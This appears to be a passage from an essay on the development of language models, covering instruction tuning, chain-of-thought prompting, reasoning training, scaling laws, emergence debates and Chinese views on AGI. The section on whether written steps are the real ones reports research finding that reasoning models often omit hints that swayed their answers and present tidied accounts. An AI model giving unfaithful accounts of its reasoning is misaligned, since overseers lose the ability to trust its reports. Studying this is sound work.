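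*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Adding examples to GPT-3's prompt narrowed the gap, but raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

The prompts came from OpenAI's service, so the comparison measures how well the models did what customers asked, not whether the small model knew more or was better at arithmetic. GPT-3 may well have been able to solve many of the same tasks, but it often didn't respond to a request by carrying it out.

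A cheaper method is to rewrite existing datasets as instructions. In their Fudan survey, Shu and colleagues consider this data good but too narrow to cover what real users want, which is why OpenAI paid people to write instructions. Many developers have since trained small models on the output of stronger ones. According to the survey, this teaches basic instruction-following, but the small models still follow complex instructions poorly and make up facts.

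### Writing out the steps

A worked answer to the library problem contains the number 60, which appears in neither the question nor the final answer. A model that answers immediately must compute and use that number within a single pass through its layers. If it writes "60" first, it can read the number back from the text through attention. Writing out intermediate steps helped models with edited facts on multi-step questions for much the same reason.

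*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) made this into a method by giving worked solutions instead of bare answers in the prompt's examples. This raised the score of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems like the library one. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) then showed that the examples were not essential. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's score on the same test from 10.4% to 40.7%.

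Wang and colleagues (2022) added a vote, which they called self-consistency. The model solves the same problem many times with some randomness, and the most common final answer wins. If it gets 43 six times out of ten, 77 twice (by adding the 17) and two other numbers once each, the vote gives 43. This raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting works because correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones, so it cannot help when a model makes the same mistake most of the time.

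In 2022, small models gained nothing from these methods. Shu and colleagues report that asking models with fewer than about ten billion parameters to write out steps lowered their accuracy, because they wrote fluent steps that didn't follow from one another. Training small models on solutions written by a larger model helped, but usually weakened their other abilities somewhat.

### Whether the ability came from code

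In early 2023, a popular explanation was that models had learned this kind of reasoning from program code, which also breaks problems into explicit steps. The evidence was mostly circumstantial. OpenAI's models became much better at reasoning after the company trained them on code, but it had also changed other things.

Shu and colleagues doubted the explanation. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, had trained on a lot of code from GitHub but showed no chain-of-thought ability, while UnifiedQA and Microsoft's KOSMOS showed some after training on little code. These comparisons have the same weakness as the original argument, since the models differ in many other ways.

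Aryabumi and colleagues tested the effect of code fairly in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024) by training otherwise similar models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, with and without it. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 50 to about 54. This supports a real but modest benefit, but it can't show where chain of thought came from, because models of this size were too small to benefit from it.

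### Training the reasoning itself

Until 2024, models mostly produced a chain of thought when a user requested one. OpenAI trained o1, presented in September of that year, to reason this way. *Belajar untuk menalar dengan LLM* (2024), the Indonesian version of OpenAI's announcement, explains that reinforcement learning taught o1 to break problems down, detect its own mistakes and try another approach when one fails. Its accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question.

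By then the best models scored too high on GSM8K for the test to distinguish between them, so OpenAI used the AIME, a competition for strong American secondary-school students. On the 2024 problems, with one attempt per problem, GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74%. Voting over 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, so self-consistency still helped a model that had learned to reason in training. Using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

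OpenAI did not publish the training method in detail, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first version, R1-Zero, started from a pre-trained model and saw no worked solutions at all. For each problem it wrote a group of attempts, and a simple program checked the final answers. An attempt with reward r then counted as better or worse than its group by

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

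Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the library problem end in 43, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely. This example leaves out DeepSeek's additional reward for following a fixed layout. R1-Zero's score on the same AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore first fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable solutions.

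InstructGPT's reward came from a network trained to predict which responses people would prefer, while R1-Zero's came mostly from checking whether answers were correct. Checking answers gives a reward that is harder to exploit, but it only works where a program can do the checking, as in mathematics and coding. Both methods change the model's parameters, so users no longer have to ask for the reasoning steps.

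### Whether the written steps are the real ones

A reward for the final answer favours any text that leads to 43, whether or not it describes how the model got there. In one of OpenAI's examples, an early version of o1 had to break a code in which each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet. It tried anagrams and sums, and miscounted the letters of the last word as 22 instead of 20, before eventually solving it. It then presented the user with a tidy five-step method that left out all the false starts.

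The longer reasoning behind such an answer can also leave out what influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%.

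Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for the problem without planting hints. They asked models in separate conversations whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X, and counted the pairs where a model systematically gave the same answer to both and argued for it each time. GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it in 0.04% when it reasoned at length first. Claude's lower figure is compatible with Anthropic's result, because a model can answer consistently and still not mention what influenced it.

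How much the written steps reveal probably also depends on the problem's difficulty. A current model can answer the library problem without writing anything down, so the steps it writes may be little more than presentation. It can just as easily use a hint without mentioning it. On a problem that takes pages of working, the model has to store intermediate results in the text, so a reader can see at least part of the computation that produced the answer.

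## Scale, emergent abilities and the road to AGI

Most developers had been using their extra computing power to add parameters, which a March 2022 study found inefficient. It was easy to conclude that size mattered most because chain-of-thought prompting and several other new methods helped only large models in 2022.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the computation spent on training it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted

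L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model grows and as it is trained on more text.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with fixed compute a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens. The best split is where 1% more parameters and 1% more text would reduce the error equally. N should therefore grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated these exponents in three ways and got values near one half each time. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about 3.2 times as large and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. Using an earlier scaling law, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended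 in 2020 that the same increase go to 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text.

DeepMind's model Gopher followed the older advice. Hoffmann and colleagues tested theirs by training Chinchilla on about the same budget:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Computation (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
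| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

The computation formula is approximate. A more detailed count puts Gopher at 5.76 × 10²³, so the two models' budgets were close. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Its average score also beat the 63.4% that a group of 73 forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023, more than a year later.

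By this law, GPT-3 was badly undertrained. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, but a model of its size needed around 4 trillion. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, but stresses that this minimizes only the training error for a given training budget. A developer who expects millions of users has good reason to train a smaller model for longer, because it costs less to run. Direct evidence at large scale is also limited, since Gopher and Chinchilla were the only two comparable runs.

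### Sudden abilities and how tests score them

Scaling laws predict a model's average error over all tokens, which doesn't show whether the model can add numbers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In an example from *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on a test, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

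Wei and colleagues also cite a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that its left-to-right design was the cause and suggested trying a model that reads in both directions, as BERT does. Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, later beat chance with a left-to-right design. Emergent abilities interest people who work on AI safety because dangerous ones might appear as unexpectedly as useful ones.

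Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer right |
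|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first model gets half the digits right, but on a test of 100 sums it would most likely score zero. Steady improvement in per-digit accuracy can therefore appear as a test score that stays near zero and then rises sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 and related models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved steadily as model size increased. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only when the model ranks the right option first.

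Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that as small models grew, they assigned more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They didn't think scoring could be the whole explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a model to get a long answer entirely right. Schaeffer and colleagues' account does cover these tests, because a model gets no credit until it ranks the right option first. If that happens on many questions at about the same model size, the average score jumps. When they rescored Google's LaMDA by the probability it gave each option, its jumps disappeared.

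The scoring explanation makes emergence much less mysterious, but it does less to make sudden gains predictable in practice. Someone who needs a correct sum needs every digit to be right, and the smooth improvement in single-digit accuracy helps to forecast when a model will manage that only if somebody has measured it. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the explanation fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

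Later work has done more to weaken the idea of a threshold size. Wei and colleagues had already warned that the scale at which an ability appears depends on how a model is trained. In their table, MMLU scores rise above chance at 280 billion parameters in Gopher but at 70 billion in Chinchilla, and chain of thought starts to help with word problems at 68 billion. In *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a team at Sina Weibo raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 6.7% to 80.3% through further training.

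The word "emergent" has also taken on other meanings. Some researchers use it for any ability a model wasn't explicitly trained to have, and *Ring-Zero* (2026) uses it for reasoning patterns that appeared during a trillion-parameter model's reinforcement learning.

### The reported road to AGI, by late 2026

According to second-hand descriptions of the essay, Zhang expected progress towards AGI in five directions: larger models, stronger reasoning, inputs other than text, better data and sparse models that need less compute. None of these was unusual in early 2023. Hoffmann and colleagues had called for better data the year before, and sparse models with more than a trillion parameters already existed.

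In a sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, each feed-forward layer is divided into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters and 512 experts, but uses only eight experts and about 22 billion parameters at a time. It has nearly six times as many parameters as GPT-3, all of which must fit in memory, but needs only about an eighth of the computation per token.

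The growth in model size and the move to sparse designs therefore turned out to be largely the same development. Hoffmann and colleagues had cited research suggesting that the savings from sparse designs shrink in very large models, but developers have kept building sparse models. It is hard to say how much the leading American models have grown, because their makers mostly don't publish parameter counts.

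Reasoning has advanced the most. In 2022 school-level word problems were still a serious test. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The data behind such progress is no longer mainly text that people wrote. Much of it comes from other models, and better data now means harder and more reliable data. For *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the Weibo team had stronger models write several solutions to each problem and discarded those that failed automatic checks. In the last stage of fine-tuning, the team kept only long solutions to problems that its previous model had got wrong at least three times in four.

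Language models can now take in images, video and sound, so the prediction about other senses has come true in a basic way. These inputs seem to have contributed little to the gains in mathematics, where problem and solution are both text. How much they matter for AGI depends on whether AGI has to cope with the physical world, and many Chinese scientists disagree with the language-model developers about that.

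### Chinese doubts about language models

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a Georgetown University report, collects statements by leading Chinese scientists who doubt that language models alone will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compared China's progress with these models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. He argued that they have no cognitive architecture and cannot reason causally or mathematically, and that adding parameters won't change this. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, objected that they use too much data and computation, lose old knowledge when trained on something new, and fail to detect their own errors.

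Others on the list are much less hostile. Tang Jie, who founded the language-model company Zhipu, thought scaling still had a long way to go, but that human-level AI would need to be "embodied in the world". Huang Tiejun, a former director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also expected scaling laws to hold and wanted models that process several senses in real time. Their objection concerns what text leaves out, so it could still stand even if a model kept improving at everything text contains.

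As of 2026, Zhu's point about mathematics no longer holds. Tang and Huang's point is harder to judge, because proving a result about prime numbers isn't evidence that a system can learn to handle objects. Tang's doubts deserve some extra weight because they come from someone who builds language models. By contrast, Zhu founded an institute on the premise that such models are a dead end, and Zeng Yi, another critic, is building a rival system modelled on the brain. Hannas and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate a position, so their report can't show how common it is among Chinese researchers.

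The report also counts the scoring explanation of emergence as evidence against the hope that scale brings new abilities. I don't think it is, because a model whose accuracy per digit goes from 50% to 99% has learned to add long numbers, whether the improvement was gradual or sudden.

Chinese governments have supported both sides. A Beijing city plan of May 2023 promoted large models as well as "new paths" to AGI, such as robots and brain-inspired networks.

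### Ideas or resources

The essay reportedly also held that Chinese laboratories trailed OpenAI more because they had a different idea of what language models were for than because they lacked resources. The history offers some support for this, since OpenAI needed unusual conviction to keep enlarging GPT while BERT was the more popular design.

DeepSeek provides a later test of how much scale matters. In *DeepSeek 技术创新与通用人工智能发展趋势*, Wu, Liao and Zhao (2025) credit the company with large gains in training efficiency on relatively limited hardware. In *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考*, Li Guojie (2025) writes that its success broke the superstition that heavy computation and spending are the only way to develop AI. In Xu and colleagues' June 2026 comparison, the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 scored 81.8 and 82.5 on olympiad-level mathematics, against 83.1 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The gap was wider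 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, where the Chinese models scored 87.6 and 86.0 and Gemini scored 91.9. By late 2026 the best models that anyone could download were Chinese, and they were some months behind the leading American ones.

So the laboratories closed most of the distance once they shared OpenAI's aim, as one would expect if they had mainly lacked that aim. But their quick progress is weak evidence about why they were behind, because following a proven route takes fewer resources than finding one, and a follower can train on the leader's outputs. *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, co-written by a Junlin Zhang, puts much more weight on resources. In it, Xu and colleagues complain that the cost of large models has concentrated frontier research in a few companies such as OpenAI and Google, and shut out universities and firms that have the talent but not the hardware.

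### Zhang's later views

In early 2025 Zhang wrote 从Deepseek R1看Scaling Law, an article on what DeepSeek-R1 meant for scaling laws. Zhang's friend Li Wei discusses it in *Does the New Reasoning Paradigm (Query+CoT+Answer) Support a New Scaling Law?* (2025). Li Wei doesn't mention Zhang's employer, but the name and subject make it very likely that this is the Zhang who wrote the 2023 essay.

In *The Three-Stage Scaling Laws Large Language Models* (2025), Li Wei writes that Zhang distinguished three scaling laws, one for pre-training, one for the reinforcement learning that follows, and one for the computation a model uses while answering. Li calls Zhang one of the earliest advocates in China of treating these as three S-curves. Each kind of scaling brings rapid gains at first and then smaller ones, and the next takes over. A Professor Bai, summing up the discussion of the article, suggested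 this might happen because ordinary text contains a lot of information about language, less common sense and very little explicit reasoning. Training on ever more text is therefore a wasteful way to learn reasoning, and reinforcement learning with synthetic data makes better sense.

Li Wei accepted the S-curves but counted only two. Li Wei saw no separate curve for computation at the time of use, because R1's training determines how long it thinks and a user can't make it think twice as long. Zhang agreed that users had no such control at the time. Within weeks Li Wei had softened the objection, after trying OpenAI's "deep research" function, which took up to ten minutes to answer instead of one or two. Li Wei had also argued that problems worth a week of computation, such as the Riemann hypothesis, were far from feasible for language models, but that argument held up for less than two years.

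All growth levels off eventually, so an S-curve is a safe prediction, but *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that this doesn't show when growth will level off. The post argues that if nobody understands a process well enough to see its limits, the best default is to expect it to continue for about as long as it already has.

The two reports on small reasoning models came out in November 2025 and June 2026. Both list Junlin Zhang of Sina Weibo as last author and contact, so the name and employer match. They are the work of ten and nine people, and Zhang need not share every opinion in them. The team first fine-tunes a model on many different solutions, and selects versions that solve a problem in at least one of several attempts. Reinforcement learning then works as in DeepSeek-R1, but gives each problem a weight

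w = exp(−γ · D)

where D measures how far the model's success rate on the problem is from 50%, and γ sets how strongly this counts. Problems that the model almost always or almost never solves have little influence.

The later model, VibeThinker-3B, scored 76.4 on the olympiad-level test with 3 billion parameters, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored 78.3 with 671 billion. The gap was wider on GPQA-Diamond, where VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 82.4. Xu and colleagues infer that checkable reasoning can be compressed into a small model, while broad knowledge needs many parameters. In the 2025 report, the team had still expected better methods to close the knowledge gap.

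The first half of this claim is well supported, though larger models wrote the solutions the small one learned from. The second half is plausible, since many parameters seem to be involved in recalling facts, but the science scores are poor evidence for it. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger and scored 76.2 on the same test, so some of VibeThinker's shortfall must come from its training rather than its size.

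The 2026 report also offers an answer to Li Wei's objection. For each problem, VibeThinker-3B can write 32 solutions, pick five key claims from each and try to refute them. Each solution's vote is weighted by the fifth power of the share of its claims that survive, so one refuted claim in five cuts the weight to 0.33. This raised the model's score on the 2026 AIME from 94.3 to 97.1, and anyone running the model can choose how many solutions it writes. On GPQA-Diamond it added only 2.7 points, perhaps because checking its own claims cannot give the model facts it never learned.

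Li Wei's two accounts do not mention AI safety, and the Weibo team attributes its interest in small models to cost, energy use and access to research. Zhang's view of AI safety remains unknown.
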